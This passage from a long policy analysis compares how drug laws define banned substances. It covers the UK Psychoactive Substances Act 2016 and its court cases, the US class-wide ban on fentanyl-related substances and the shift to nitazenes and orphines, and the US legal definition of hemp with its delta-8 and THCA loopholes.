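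The Act has worked fairly well in the months or years before a drug is listed. AET, MDMA, Foxy, MDPV, methylone, 4-MEC and XLR-11 all ended up on Schedule I, after which their sellers could no longer defend themselves by disputing the drug's similarity to a banned one. Under the Act, a seller who plainly means his product as a substitute for a banned drug can't be sure that a small change to the molecule will protect him from prosecution. The Act is much weaker as the main defence against a large family of drugs. When variants of fentanyl began to spread, the DEA temporarily put thousands of them on Schedule I at once in 2018, by describing the chemical features they share, rather than wait to take them to juries one by one.

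## The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016

British sellers of synthetic drugs stayed ahead of the law much as American ones did. Under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, the main UK drug law, ministers ban substances by name or by chemical structure and sort them into Classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for Class A. They must first consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a body of outside experts, which looks for evidence of harm. While the Council gathered that evidence, shops sold the new compounds as "legal highs". *An Evaluation of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (Burgess, 2021), a University of Glasgow law thesis, reports an estimate of 250 or more of these "head shops" in the UK by 2013.

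The UK Parliament's *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* defines substances by their effect rather than their chemistry, unlike the US Analogue Act, under which juries compare molecules. Section 2 covers any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it", unless the Act exempts it. A substance has such an effect if it changes a person's mental functioning or emotional state "by stimulating or depressing the person's central nervous system". A person consumes a substance by letting it or its fumes into their body in any way.

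Unlike the Analogue Act's effect clause, the British definition does not require a comparison with a banned drug. It applies whether or not the substance is strong, harmful or new. If a chemist swaps one ring of atoms for another and the product still gets people high, it still meets the definition.

### Exempting coffee and beer

A definition this wide covers beer, cigarettes and coffee. Schedule 1 of the Act therefore exempts alcohol, nicotine and tobacco, caffeine, medicinal products and food, along with drugs that the 1971 Act already controls. The Colorado judge in the AET case refused to read the Analogue Act as an effect test partly because concentrated caffeine would then be illegal. Parliament instead adopted an effect test and exempted caffeine by name.

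The effects of these products do not explain why they are exempt. Alcohol alters the mind more than many substances the Act bans, and it is exempt because people have long sold it lawfully under other rules. An effect test covers everything that has the effect, so legislators must decide separately which of those things to allow. Their exemptions reintroduce other kinds of test. The food exemption is partly a provenance test, since it leaves out food with a psychoactive ingredient that does not occur there naturally, unless food law permits the ingredient. The Home Secretary, the minister responsible for drug law, can add exemptions, but only after consulting the Advisory Council and with the approval of both Houses of Parliament.

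The offences narrow the law further, because a person who supplies a psychoactive substance commits a crime only if he knows, or is reckless about, the likelihood that someone will take it for its psychoactive effects. A shop can therefore sell glue to people who build model aeroplanes. The prosecution must also show that the supplier knew or suspected, or ought to have known or suspected, that the substance was psychoactive. This is easier to prove than the actual knowledge that American prosecutors had to show after McFadden's case. Supply carries up to seven years in prison. Possessing a psychoactive substance for one's own use is legal except in prisons and other places of detention.

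### The Advisory Council's objections

In July 2015, while the bill was before Parliament, the Advisory Council wrote to the Home Secretary, Theresa May, to object to the definition. The government had said it was concerned about novel substances, but the bill left out the word "novel" and so covered far more. The Council thought it almost impossible to list every exemption that people would want, and warned that the bill might ban harmless or even helpful herbal remedies. It also doubted that anyone could prove psychoactivity conclusively without evidence from people who had taken the drug, which hardly exists for a new compound.

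Parliament passed the bill without the word "novel". Critics writing in The Conversation in 2018 suggested that churches that burn incense and people who sell lavender might now be breaking the law. The worry about incense seems exaggerated, because priests do not burn it for a psychoactive effect. The worry about lavender is harder to dismiss, because a shop that sells lavender oil as a sleep aid expects customers to inhale it for its mild sedative effect, and the Act sets no minimum strength. The definition gives that shop little protection, but prosecutors are unlikely to pursue it.

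Ireland had already had trouble proving cases under its Criminal Justice (Psychoactive Substances) Act 2010, an earlier blanket ban with a narrower definition than the British one. The substance must be able to cause dependence, or to stimulate or depress the nervous system enough to produce hallucinations or a "significant" change in, for example, mood, perception or movement. Most of Ireland's head shops closed soon after the law took effect, but police brought very few cases to court, and the law produced only a handful of convictions in its first five years. Police depended on scientists to testify that a compound had the required effect on people, and the scientists often could not do so for drugs that nobody had studied.

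British prosecutors rely on laboratory tests to show that a substance is psychoactive. According to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), a forensic laboratory first matches the seized drug to a reference sample. Government scientists then supply expert witness statements and test results on whether that compound acts in ways that would make it psychoactive. Several defendants argued that such tests could not show what a synthetic cannabinoid does to a person, but Crown Court judges ruled against them. The method is weaker for unfamiliar compounds, which are the substances Parliament wrote the Act to cover. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Have legislative changes curbed use of 'legal highs'?*, the pharmacist Amira Guirguis points out that nobody is going to take a drug in front of a court to prove that it works, and that laboratory results are hard to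 interpret when a substance turns up for the first time.

### Laughing gas and poppers

The cases that tested the definition in the higher courts concerned nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, which Joseph Priestley first made in 1772. Dentists and midwives use it for pain relief, and caterers use it to whip cream. People also inhale it from balloons for fun, usually after buying canisters made for caterers. In August 2017, judges in Southwark and Taunton ruled that the gas was an exempt medicinal product, and the defendants went free, according to Chemistry World's *Nitrous oxide causes UK drug law confusion*. Local Government Lawyer's *Home Office will continue to pursue 'hippy crack' cases* reported that the government's own expert witness had told a court the same thing.

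The publicity led four convicted men to seek an appeal. Police had found 408 canisters in Sonny Chapman's car and 13,800 in his storage unit, and he had told the jury that nearly all of them were for whipping cream in his catering business. In *R v Chapman & Ors* (2017), the men's lawyer argued before the Court of Appeal that a gas with recognised medical benefits is a medicine whatever the seller's purpose.

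Lord Burnett, the Lord Chief Justice, disagreed. The Act borrows its definition of a medicinal product from European law, which requires some benefit to health and leaves courts to decide case by case. Manufacturers had made these canisters for catering, the men had meant to supply the gas for recreation, and inhaling it that way carried some risk. The same gas can therefore be exempt when a dentist uses it but illegal to supply for recreation. Although the Act defines drugs by their effect, the result depended on where the canisters came from and what the defendants intended.

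Just before the hearing, the men's solicitors produced a paper by David Nutt, a neuropsychopharmacologist at Imperial College London. Nutt argued that nobody had proved that nitrous oxide was psychoactive as the Act defines it, and that some of its effects might come indirectly from the relaxation of blood vessels. The judges refused to admit the paper and remarked that the definition does not distinguish direct from indirect effects. In August 2018, in *R v Rochester*, another nitrous oxide case, the Court of Appeal made a binding ruling that the Act covers substances with only an indirect effect.

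That ruling undermined the government's position on poppers. Poppers are alkyl nitrites, liquids whose vapour gives a rush lasting a few minutes and relaxes smooth muscle. Many gay men use them during sex. When MPs voted on the bill in January 2016, they believed it would ban poppers, according to BuzzFeed News' *Poppers Are Not Covered By New Legal High Ban, Say Experts*. Two months later the Advisory Council advised that it would not, because in its view a psychoactive substance had to act directly on the brain, whereas poppers widen blood vessels outside the blood-brain barrier. The minister, Karen Bradley, accepted this in a letter quoted in PinkNews' *Government ditches plans to ban poppers in latest u-turn* (2016), so nobody wrote an exemption for poppers.

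Two years later *Rochester* brought poppers within the Act, although Parliament had not changed the definition. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs' *Alkyl nitrites* (2024) calls the lawfulness of supplying them uncertain. The government asked the Council in 2020 to advise on an explicit exemption, and the Council sent draft wording in May 2024. Shops sell the bottles as room deodorisers or boot cleaner, often with a label that warns against inhaling the contents. Sellers of synthetic cannabis in the United States similarly disguised their product as "potpourri". The labelling of poppers may add to the danger, because someone who believes it might swallow the liquid, which is far more hazardous than breathing the vapour.

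An American defendant could challenge a definition like this as void for vagueness, but British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a defendant can argue only about what the words mean or ask for a lighter sentence. In the summer of 2017, when some judges were ruling that nitrous oxide was exempt, a man named Halpin was found at a festival with 1,709 canisters. He delayed his case to wait for *Rochester* and pleaded guilty after losing hope that the gas would be ruled exempt. According to Crimeline's *Halpin [2019] EWCA Crim 892* (2019), his lawyers said in mitigation that he had honestly believed the gas was not covered. He received a suspended sentence of 12 months.

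### After the ban

The Act required the government to review it after 30 months. For the 2018 review, Home Office researchers compared figures on enforcement, sales, use and harm from before and after 26 May 2016, when the law took effect. They had no control group because the ban started across the whole UK at once. Ministers also made the most common synthetic cannabinoids Class B drugs in December 2016, so the researchers could not be sure which law had caused any later change.

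The Act's clearest effect was on shops. Within six months, police forces had identified 332 retailers that no longer sold the drugs and 31 head shops that had shut down. Police had made 492 arrests by December 2016, and prosecutors had brought about 270 cases by early 2018. Enforcement was small in scale, with 215 prosecutions under the new Act in England and Wales in 2017, compared with about 42,000 under the 1971 Act. Most shops complied without resistance, and one police officer said that 14 of the 24 in his area had closed before his force could deliver its warning letters. Shopkeepers could no longer confirm that their stock was legal by checking a list of banned drugs, as McFadden had done in New York. The Act's definition was not the only cause of the decline, however. In Scotland, a police operation in October 2015 had already almost ended the trade, and authorities in Belfast had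 used consumer protection law for the same purpose.

In England and Wales, the share of people aged 16 to 24 who had used a new psychoactive substance in the past year fell from 2.6 percent in 2015/16 to 1.2 percent in 2016/17 and stayed there the following year, according to a large household crime survey. The researchers thought the Act had probably caused the fall, since overall drug use had not dropped and people did not seem to have become less willing to admit using these drugs. The decline was concentrated among people who also took other illegal drugs, which suggests that higher prices and the loss of shops selling the new substances mattered more than respect for the law.

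Nitrous oxide, which the Act also covers, did not follow this pattern. About 9 percent of people in the same age group used it in 2016/17, compared with 7.6 percent in 2013/14, a difference that was not statistically significant. It was the most popular drug in the survey after cannabis, and buyers did not need head shops because they could easily order caterers' canisters online.

The household survey misses people in prison and most homeless people, and the evidence for these groups was worse. Street dealers who already sold heroin and crack began selling synthetic cannabinoids, known as "spice", sometimes near the shops that had just stopped selling them. In England, the number of adults in treatment for new substances in prisons and other secure settings rose by a third in a year, to 4,816. In Manchester, test purchases after the ban found products up to 700 times stronger than those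 the head shops had sold. The review did not blame the Act for this, because synthetic cannabinoids were becoming more potent around the world. But buyers now got them in plain, unbranded bags, so they could tell even less about what they were taking.

The government had also promised to end the "cat and mouse" game between chemists and ministers, but the review concluded that this did not appear to have happened. Forensic laboratories found eight substances new to the UK in 2016/17, the same number as the year before and twice as many as in 2014/15. These are small numbers from a changing set of samples, and a Welsh testing project found that the number of different new drugs in circulation had fallen from 128 to 73. Still, new drugs kept arriving, even though the effect test should have removed any reason to invent a drug that British law does not name.

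The review offers two explanations. Chemists serve a world market, so they still have a reason to evade other countries' lists. The British list also still matters, because the 1971 Act has heavier penalties. A dealer faces at most seven years for an unlisted drug but up to life for supplying a Class A drug, so he still has a reason to switch to unlisted drugs, even though they are illegal too.

Later evaluations have been harsher. Burgess argues that the Act failed at most of its aims, and that the Home Office avoided a difficult question by counting only the end of *open* sales as success. The shops had paid tax, some had refused to sell to children, and in later years much of what they sold was accurately labelled. The street market that replaced them is at best a doubtful improvement.

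The rise in deaths is the critics' strongest evidence. *Deaths from novel psychoactive substances in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* (Deen, Claridge and colleagues, 2021) counted deaths in which coroners' reports showed a new psychoactive substance in the body, and found 91 in the three years before the Act and 202 in the three years after. This is an increase of 122 percent, though the paper gives it as 222 percent. Other drug deaths in the same database rose by only 8 percent. The people who died after the ban were older and more likely to live in the poorest areas than those who died before it. The Home Office had reported a fall in England and Wales, from 42 deaths to 30, but it looked at only one year after the ban, counted only deaths where the certificate named the drug, and warned that the numbers were too low to show a trend.

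A before-and-after count of deaths cannot show that the Act caused any of them. Synthetic cannabinoids and the sedative etizolam account for most of the increase, and ministers put many of these drugs under the 1971 Act soon after the new law took effect. Deaths involving new stimulants fell sharply. Deaths involving cocaine rose from 1,346 to 2,393, possibly because former head shop customers switched to it, but cocaine was also becoming much purer at the time.

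### Back to the list

In November 2023 the government made nitrous oxide a Class C drug under the 1971 Act, against the Advisory Council's advice. This made it a crime to possess the gas for recreational use, which the 2016 Act did not do, and doubled the maximum sentence for supply to 14 years. The first person convicted after the change, Thomas Salton, received a total of 35 months for possessing drugs with intent to supply, according to the Crown Prosecution Service.

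Listing nitrous oxide by name settled whether it is psychoactive, but caterers still need it, so the law still depends on how people intend to use it. Under UK government guidance, sellers should take reasonable steps to check that a customer has a legitimate use, for example by training shop staff to notice when someone is probably buying the gas to get high.

Ministers have kept using chemical definitions for other drugs. Cathinones are stimulants that include mephedrone, once a popular legal high. The 1971 Act bans them by describing their shared structure, but the description misses some psychoactive cathinones. In *Response letter from Sarah Jones to the ACMD (accessible)*, Jones accepted the Advisory Council's recommendation to widen the description and make the missing ones Class B. The 2016 Act already made it illegal to supply them for their effects. Putting them in Class B adds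 a ban on possession and longer sentences, and prosecutors no longer have to prove what each compound does to the brain.

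## The class ban on fentanyl-related substances

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that doctors use for severe pain. It is about 50 times as potent as heroin, but it is on Schedule II rather than Schedule I because it has a medical use. In 2013 a close chemical relative, acetyl fentanyl, appeared on the illicit market in the United States, and when the DEA banned it, dealers brought in others. According to the DEA's fact sheet *Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), the agency put 17 of these relatives on Schedule I one at a time between 2015 and 1 February 2018. While reviewing the 17, it collected reports from a limited number of places, which included at least 492 deaths.

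DEA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that even an emergency listing usually took more than a year. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) reports that officials saw the result as a game of "whack-a-mole", in which new compounds appeared while the last one was still being processed.

The DEA changed its approach on 6 February 2018 with a temporary order (Federal Register, 2018) that put on Schedule I every substance that differs from fentanyl in specified ways, including thousands that nobody had yet sold or made. The DEA based this definition on one that Britain had used for the same family of substances since 1986.

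### Five changes to one molecule

A fentanyl molecule has a ring of six atoms in the middle. On one side of this ring is a short tail, two carbon atoms long, with another ring at its end. On the opposite side is a nitrogen atom that holds two things: a third ring, and a small cluster of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen called an acyl group. A substance falls within the definition if a chemist could get from fentanyl to it by one or more of these changes:

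- replacing the ring at the end of the tail with any other single ring
- attaching certain common groups of atoms to the tail, such as a fluorine atom or a nitro group
- attaching groups from a slightly longer list to the central ring
- replacing the third ring with any other single ring of the flat, stable kind that chemists call aromatic
- replacing the acyl group with a different acyl group

Para-fluoro furanyl fentanyl, which the DEA first identified after the order, has two of the changes, a fluorine atom on the third ring and a different acyl group. Small changes can greatly affect potency. Carfentanil, which was already on the schedules by name, has six more atoms than fentanyl on the central ring and is 100 times as potent.

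The definition does not cover other alterations. For example, shortening the tail by one carbon atom produces benzylfentanyl, which the DEA left out on purpose. It had banned benzylfentanyl in 1985 because the structure looked like fentanyl's, and lifted the ban the next year after finding no evidence that people would abuse it.

Congress later copied the five changes into the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), or HALT Fentanyl Act. The Attorney General may publish a list of substances that fit the definition, but a substance that fits is illegal whether or not it is listed. Unlike McFadden, who had only the DEA's list to go by, a seller who knows the structure of his product can now check it against the five changes to see whether the ban covers it. This does not help a street dealer who does not know what is in his powder.

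### Ten extensions

To make the emergency ban permanent, the DEA needed the usual eight-factor evaluation from the Department of Health and Human Services. By March 2021 the department had evaluated 15 members of the class and found that all were active opioids with a high potential for abuse. But it doubted that anyone could evaluate a class of thousands of substances, many of which did not exist. Only Congress could make the ban permanent without that evaluation.

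Congress extended the order ten times, first in February 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025). Some of the extensions were a few lines in spending bills. On the morning that a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) met in December 2021 to discuss a permanent ban, a bill was introduced to move the deadline from the end of January to 18 February.

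The delay was partly over what to do about substances in the class that turned out to be harmless. In 2019 a group of federal agencies recommended a permanent ban with a quick process for removing such substances. The health department would have to consider only four of the eight factors, and the DEA would have to act within 90 days if a substance had no potential for abuse. More than 100 civil rights groups objected more broadly, mainly to long mandatory sentences.

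President Trump signed the HALT Fentanyl Act on 16 July 2025, eleven weeks before the last extension would have run out. The act made it easier for scientists to get permission to study Schedule I drugs, but the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) notes that the act has no quick procedure for removing harmless members of the class from Schedule I. They can be removed only through the ordinary procedure or another act of Congress. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit over marijuana calculated that the government took about nine years on average to decide petitions under the ordinary procedure.

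### What the checklist replaces

The class definition turns what Kaplow calls a standard into a rule, because juries no longer decide whether a substance is similar enough to a controlled one. For a substance in the class, the prosecutor needs a laboratory report that identifies the molecule. The prosecutor doesn't need testimony about its effects or proof that the seller meant people to consume it, but must still prove that the defendant knew he was dealing in a controlled substance. Two juries should no longer reach opposite answers about the legal status of the same compound.

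The DEA defends the rule by arguing that drugs with similar structures tend to have similar effects, and that chemists understand this relationship well for opioids. Benzylfentanyl is an exception. Another is naloxone, a drug outside the fentanyl family that paramedics use to reverse overdoses. It resembles oxycodone in structure but blocks the effects of opioids. Researchers told GAO that the class might contain a similar, undiscovered antidote, and that scientists avoid studying Schedule I drugs because of the approvals they need.

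The number of useful or inert compounds in the class is hard to estimate. Of 31 relatives of fentanyl that would fit the definition if the DEA had not scheduled them by name, five are on Schedule II because they have medical uses. One is remifentanil, a painkiller used in surgery. The named drugs are the ones that drug companies or dealers had already found worth making, so the same proportion may not hold for the whole class.

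The rule also prevents a defendant from arguing that his substance has no effect. Justice Department officials told GAO that a prosecution over an inert compound was unlikely, but that they had no specific guidance on the matter. Advocates knew of at least three people charged after 2018 with Schedule I offences over benzylfentanyl, which the definition excludes. In one case, prosecutors sought a mandatory minimum sentence.

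A dealer with 400 grams of a mixture containing fentanyl faces at least ten years in prison. For a fentanyl analogue, the threshold is 100 grams, and the HALT Fentanyl Act applies this lower threshold to the whole class of fentanyl-related substances. Because the weight includes everything in the mixture, a dealer can face the ten-year minimum for 100 grams of powder containing only a trace of an untested substance in the class.

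### The opioid receptor bill

Congress could instead have passed the Modernizing Drug Enforcement Act of 2019, which would have put "mu opioid receptor agonists" on Schedule I. These are substances that activate the mu opioid receptor, a protein on nerve cells, as morphine, heroin and fentanyl do. Like the British test of whether a substance is psychoactive, the bill's test was based on effect. It was narrower because it covered activity at only one receptor, which a laboratory can measure without giving the drug to a person.

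Such a test would fix the two main faults in the fentanyl definition. Inert relatives of fentanyl would be legal, and so would naloxone, which occupies the receptor without activating it. Opioids from unrelated chemical families would be illegal as soon as someone made them.

But the test would have needed many exemptions, since hospitals use morphine every day. Loperamide, the active ingredient in a common non-prescription diarrhoea medicine, activates the same receptor in the gut. The British Parliament had the same problem with coffee and beer. Legislators would also have had to decide how strong the activity must be, or leave that to juries.

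The DEA had another objection to effect tests. It told GAO that if the definition had included a drug's action in the body, nobody would know whether a new substance was illegal until someone had tested it. Health officials preferred to include the drug's action, because a substance would then have shown its potential for abuse before it went on Schedule I. Both points are sound, and the choice depends on whether the law should treat an untested substance as dangerous or as harmless. For a family in which two milligrams can kill, treating it as dangerous seems better, though the case for doing so would be stronger if harmless members could be taken off the schedule quickly.

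Congress had combined the two approaches in 2012, when it banned synthetic cannabinoids that belong to one of five structural classes and also activate the cannabinoid receptor. This definition excludes inert compounds. But even a drug that strongly activates the receptor remains unscheduled if it falls outside the five classes, as XLR-11 did, until the DEA lists it by name.

### Few cases under the class order

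Federal courts have sentenced far more people for trafficking fentanyl itself than for trafficking its relatives, and almost nobody under the class order. The Congressional Research Service gives these figures, in which the analogue column includes the class order cases:

| Fiscal year | Fentanyl | Fentanyl analogues | Under the class order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 895 | 126 | 2 |
| 2020 | 1,023 | 122 | 1 |
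| 2021 | 1,533 | 123 | not available |
| 2022 | 2,366 | 145 | not available |
| 2023 | 3,085 | 269 | not available |
| 2024 | 3,639 | 348 | not available |

By December 2020 prosecutors had brought only eight cases that relied on the class order. The DEA would say the order was working, since its purpose was to remove the reason for making new variants. But there are other explanations. Dealers usually sell mixtures, and in at least 143 of the 194 analogue cases that federal prosecutors reported for fiscal year 2019, the drugs included something else on Schedule I. The class also excludes any fentanyl relative that the DEA has listed by name, and the agency has continued to list them. In September 2025, two months after the HALT Fentanyl Act, the DEA (2025) permanently listed seven members of the class individually.

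The DEA's best-known evidence of deterrence is weaker than it looks. Police laboratories reported 7,058 encounters with unlisted fentanyl analogues in 2016 and 2017, but only 787 in 2018 and 2019. Shortly before the order, however, the DEA had listed 11 of the analogues by name, which took them out of the count. With the 5,065 reports of those 11 in 2018 and 2019 included, the total fell by about a sixth, to 5,852.

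The count of new compounds is better evidence. The DEA identified 26 new fentanyl analogues in the 25 months before the order and 12 in the 30 months after it. Dealers also sold much less of the newer ones. Laboratories reported acryl fentanyl alone 2,149 times in 2016 and 2017, more than four times the total for all 12 compounds that appeared after the order.

### Nitazenes and orphines

Chemists at the Swiss company CIBA made the first nitazenes in the late 1950s while looking for a safer painkiller than morphine. The drugs were too potent for medical use, and the strongest known today is about 40 times as potent as fentanyl in laboratory tests. Like fentanyl, they activate the mu opioid receptor, but they have a different core structure, so none of the five changes to fentanyl produces a nitazene.

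*Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* (Scully, Castle and colleagues, 2026), a study of deaths in the Australian state of Victoria, traces the spread of these synthetic opioids. A Canadian laboratory found isotonitazene in a toxicology case in March 2019, and cases in Europe and the United States followed in July. The DEA listed isotonitazene as a controlled substance in August 2020 and its use fell sharply, but metonitazene began to cause overdoses that November, and several more nitazenes appeared over the next two years. By 2023 nitazenes made up 43 percent of newly detected synthetic opioids worldwide. Many of them do not appear in the patents of the 1950s, which means people are still designing new ones.

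China, a major source of these drugs, banned the whole nitazene family in July 2025. Reports of another family, the orphines, then increased in Europe. The European Union Drugs Agency considers the two events "likely linked" (*Understanding Europe's drug situation in 2026*, 2026). Orphines resemble brorphine, an earlier street opioid. One of them, cychlorphine, emerged in the United States in late 2025, and by August 2026 laboratories had found it in at least ten states (Kusko and Aldy, *Cychlorphine*, 2026). *Drug 10 times stronger than fentanyl claiming lives in the US* (McRae, 2026) reports more than 40 American deaths from cychlorphine. *Beyond Nitazenes* (Moens, 2026) reports hundreds of deaths across the United States and Europe from the opioids that followed the nitazenes.

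Switching families can make the drugs more dangerous even when the new drug is no stronger. Kusko and Aldy describe a patient who stopped breathing properly after taking what she thought was only alprazolam, a sedative. The hospital's urine test was negative for opioids because it does not detect cychlorphine. The test strips people use to check their drugs for fentanyl or nitazenes miss it too.

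China again responded with a class ban. It banned all orphines from 1 October 2026, in addition to its bans on fentanyl-related substances, synthetic cannabinoids and nitazenes, according to Xinhua's *China tightens control over orphine-related substances* (2026).

The European totals cover every kind of new drug, not only opioids. Drink and Drugs News' *NPS still being detected in Europe* reports that the EUDA was monitoring 1,050 new psychoactive substances in 2026, 50 of which had first appeared in Europe in 2025. About 100 appeared each year at the peak, in 2014 and 2015. Nine new orphines had appeared in two years and were linked to nearly 20 deaths.

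The fall from 100 new drugs a year to 50 fits the view that class bans have reduced their variety, but much else changed over the same decade, including the closure of shops that sold legal highs. Even at the lower rate, a new drug reaches Europe about once a week.

### Did the bans cause the shifts?

The evidence is strongest for changes within a drug family. Isotonitazene faded soon after the DEA listed it, and a close relative replaced it within three months. The switch is hard to explain except as a response to the listing.

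It is less clear that bans moved the market from one drug family to the next. Scully and colleagues say only that the American and Chinese fentanyl bans are "associated with" the emergence of other opioids. The first nitazene case came a year after the American order but two months before China's ban took effect in May 2019. Chinese manufacturers may have expected the ban, which American officials suggested to GAO as one reason seizures of fentanyl from China were already falling in the 16 months before it. But dealers were selling opioids from outside the fentanyl family before either country banned the class, and the DEA listed one of them, U-47700, in 2016.

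The dates for orphines are similarly imprecise. The nine new orphines in Europe appeared over two years, a period that began before China's nitazene ban, and McRae's count of American deaths also covers two years. The ban may have sped up a change that had already begun.

Price and supply may explain part of the shift in the United States. In the second half of 2018, deaths involving fentanyl rose while deaths involving its analogues fell, which suggests that traffickers were switching to ordinary fentanyl. Mexican groups were importing chemical ingredients and making fentanyl themselves. American border officers made 352 seizures of fentanyl or its analogues from China in fiscal year 2018 and 10 in the first ten months of fiscal year 2020, while seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669. Buyers who could get cheap fentanyl from Mexico had little reason to buy Chinese analogues, whether or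 not the analogues were legal.

That explanation does not work for most European countries, where illicit fentanyl was never common. A heroin shortage does not explain the change there either, since large Afghan stockpiles have kept the supply fairly stable. The EUDA's account, in which producers switch drugs to evade controls, is more plausible there, but the controls that matter may be those in the country of manufacture. Producers also have other reasons to switch. A potent drug is easier to smuggle because a smaller parcel holds as many doses, and a drug that tests do not detect is easier to sell.

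Opponents of the class ban argued that continued overdose deaths showed it had failed. Human Rights Watch (2021) pointed out that overdose deaths involving synthetic opioids rose by nearly 40 percent in the year to May 2020, two years into the ban. Most of those deaths probably involved fentanyl itself, which was already illegal to sell on the street, so the figure is a poor test of a ban on related substances. It does show that such a ban could do little on its own to reduce overdose deaths.

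A ban on all mu opioid agonists would have covered nitazenes from the start, and probably orphines too. That would have made prosecution easier. But Britain's effect test already covers both families, and new drugs have continued to reach the country.

In the United States, the class ban still applies only to fentanyl-related substances, and the DEA lists many other opioids individually. In August 2026 it temporarily listed three compounds related to kratom, a Southeast Asian tree whose leaves have mild opioid effects (DEA, *Schedules of Controlled Substances*, 2026). Another order, effective 9 December, covers 7-hydroxymitragynine, an opioid that occurs in the leaves in small amounts. According to EconoTimes (2026), the order applies only above set concentrations, so it covers the concentrated products and not the plant.

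## The US definition of hemp

Hemp and marijuana are the same species, *Cannabis sativa*. From 1970 to 2018 the Controlled Substances Act treated almost everything made from the plant as marijuana, with exceptions such as stalks and sterilised seeds. Farmers wanted to grow low-THC varieties for fibre, food and wellness products, and Senator Mitch McConnell of Kentucky secured a provision in the 2018 farm bill that let them.

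The provision defined hemp as the cannabis plant and any part of it, including "all derivatives, extracts, cannabinoids", with no more than 0.3 percent delta-9 THC by dry weight. Cannabinoids are compounds found in cannabis. Delta-9 THC is the main one that causes a high, while cannabidiol, or CBD, is not intoxicating. Federal law no longer classified anything that met this definition as marijuana.

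To count as hemp, a product had to come from a cannabis plant, which is a provenance test, and contain very little of one compound, which a laboratory could measure. The definition did not depend on whether the product would get anyone high.

### Staying under 0.3 percent

The simplest way to sell an intoxicating product as hemp was to make it heavy. The limit on delta-9 THC is a percentage of weight, so a four-gram gummy could contain 12 milligrams and still comply. Many THC gummies and drinks contain 5 or 10 milligrams.

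Delta-8 THC differs from delta-9 in the position of one double bond and has similar intoxicating effects. The cannabis plant contains only traces of it, so manufacturers extracted CBD from legal hemp and converted it into delta-8 in a laboratory. They could then make a strong vape liquid with hardly any delta-9 in it.

Sellers offered raw cannabis flower as hemp without chemically processing it. Raw cannabis holds much of its THC as an acid, THCA, which turns into delta-9 only when heated. The unheated flower contained less than 0.3 percent delta-9, but it had the same effect as ordinary marijuana when customers smoked it.

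These products reached petrol stations and convenience stores nationwide, including in states that banned recreational marijuana. AK Futures, which sold delta-8 vapes under the brand name Cake, said it had revenue of $60 million over nine months. ABC News' *$28B hemp THC industry fights to save itself from looming federal ban* (2026) quotes an estimate by Whitney Economics, a firm that studies the market, that a ban threatens $28.3 billion in retail revenue and 225,000 jobs. The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the ban works and that customers do not switch to other products from the same shops.

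### Three meanings of "synthetic"

The best-known ruling on delta-8 came from a lawsuit by AK Futures against Boyd Street Distro, a Los Angeles wholesaler, for selling counterfeit Cake vapes. Boyd Street did not deny that the vapes were counterfeit, but argued that nobody can own a trademark in an illegal product, so the judges had to decide whether delta-8 was legal.

In *AK Futures v. Boyd Street Distro* (2022), Boyd Street argued before the Ninth Circuit that delta-8 THC was synthetic because it had to go through a manufacturing process. It relied on a 2020 DEA statement that all "synthetically derived" THC remained on Schedule I. Judge Fisher replied that the definition of hemp covers all derivatives of the plant and "precludes a distinction based on manufacturing method". He also thought the DEA agreed, since a 2021 letter from the agency had used "synthetic" for delta-8 made from non-cannabis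 materials. Boyd Street also argued that Congress had meant to legalise only industrial hemp. Fisher answered that if Congress had created a loophole by accident, Congress should fix it.

The DEA later took a narrower view of hemp. It decided that THC acetate ester (THCO) was a controlled substance even when made from hemp, because THCO does not occur in the cannabis plant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Federal Definition of Hemp* (2025), another federal appeals court rejected this view and held that THCO was hemp too.

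By then people had judged origin in three ways. Fisher looked at the raw material, Boyd Street at the manufacturing process, and the DEA, in the case of THCO, at whether the molecule exists in nature. The National Law Review points out that no statute or court had clearly defined "synthetic THC". Laws on fake nudes have the same ambiguity, since some depend on whose photograph the maker started with and others on the software they used.

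The *AK Futures* ruling is weaker evidence about delta-8 products than its wide influence suggests. It upheld only a preliminary order, and the court called its conclusion tentative. The judges relied on the company's sworn statement that its liquid came from hemp and stayed below the limit, and Boyd Street had offered nothing to contradict it. A laboratory could have measured the delta-9 but could not have determined the delta-8's origin from the molecule alone, because delta-8 made from CBD is identical to the delta-8 in the plant.

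### How far the origin test was to blame

Most of the loophole came from limiting only delta-9 THC. If Congress had limited total THC in 2018, THCA flower and delta-8 vape liquid would have been illegal wherever they came from, and a cap in milligrams per package would have dealt with the gummies. The plant requirement also contributed, because the word "derivatives" has no clear limit. A chemist can put a hemp extract through a series of reactions and still call the result a derivative of hemp.

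The hemp definition also creates a different incentive from a ban on AI-generated images. Because the definition grants permission, a seller wants his product to qualify as hemp and has reason to advertise where it came from. AK Futures printed a code on its packaging that let customers check the THC content. Someone who makes a fake nude where the law forbids only AI-generated ones has reason to hide how he made it. Provenance is therefore likely to be harder to prove for images than it was for hemp.

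On the other hand, hemp sellers had billions of dollars at stake and could pay lawyers to study the wording. Someone who posts a fake picture of a former girlfriend has probably never read the statute. A company that sells software for making such pictures is more like the hemp sellers.

### The 2025 definition

In November 2025 McConnell closed the loophole himself by inserting a new definition of hemp into the spending law that ended the government shutdown. Congress gave the industry a year before the definition took effect. The new definition keeps the plant requirement and the 0.3 percent figure, but the limit covers total THC, including THCA. Hemp grown for fibre, grain or seed oil remains legal.

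The law then excludes several kinds of product from the definition. These would count as marijuana or controlled THC:

| Product contains | Kind of test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A cannabinoid the plant cannot produce | Provenance | THCO |
| A cannabinoid the plant can produce, but which someone made outside it | Provenance | Delta-8 converted from CBD |
| More than 0.4 milligrams of total THC per container | Measured amount | Most THC gummies and drinks |
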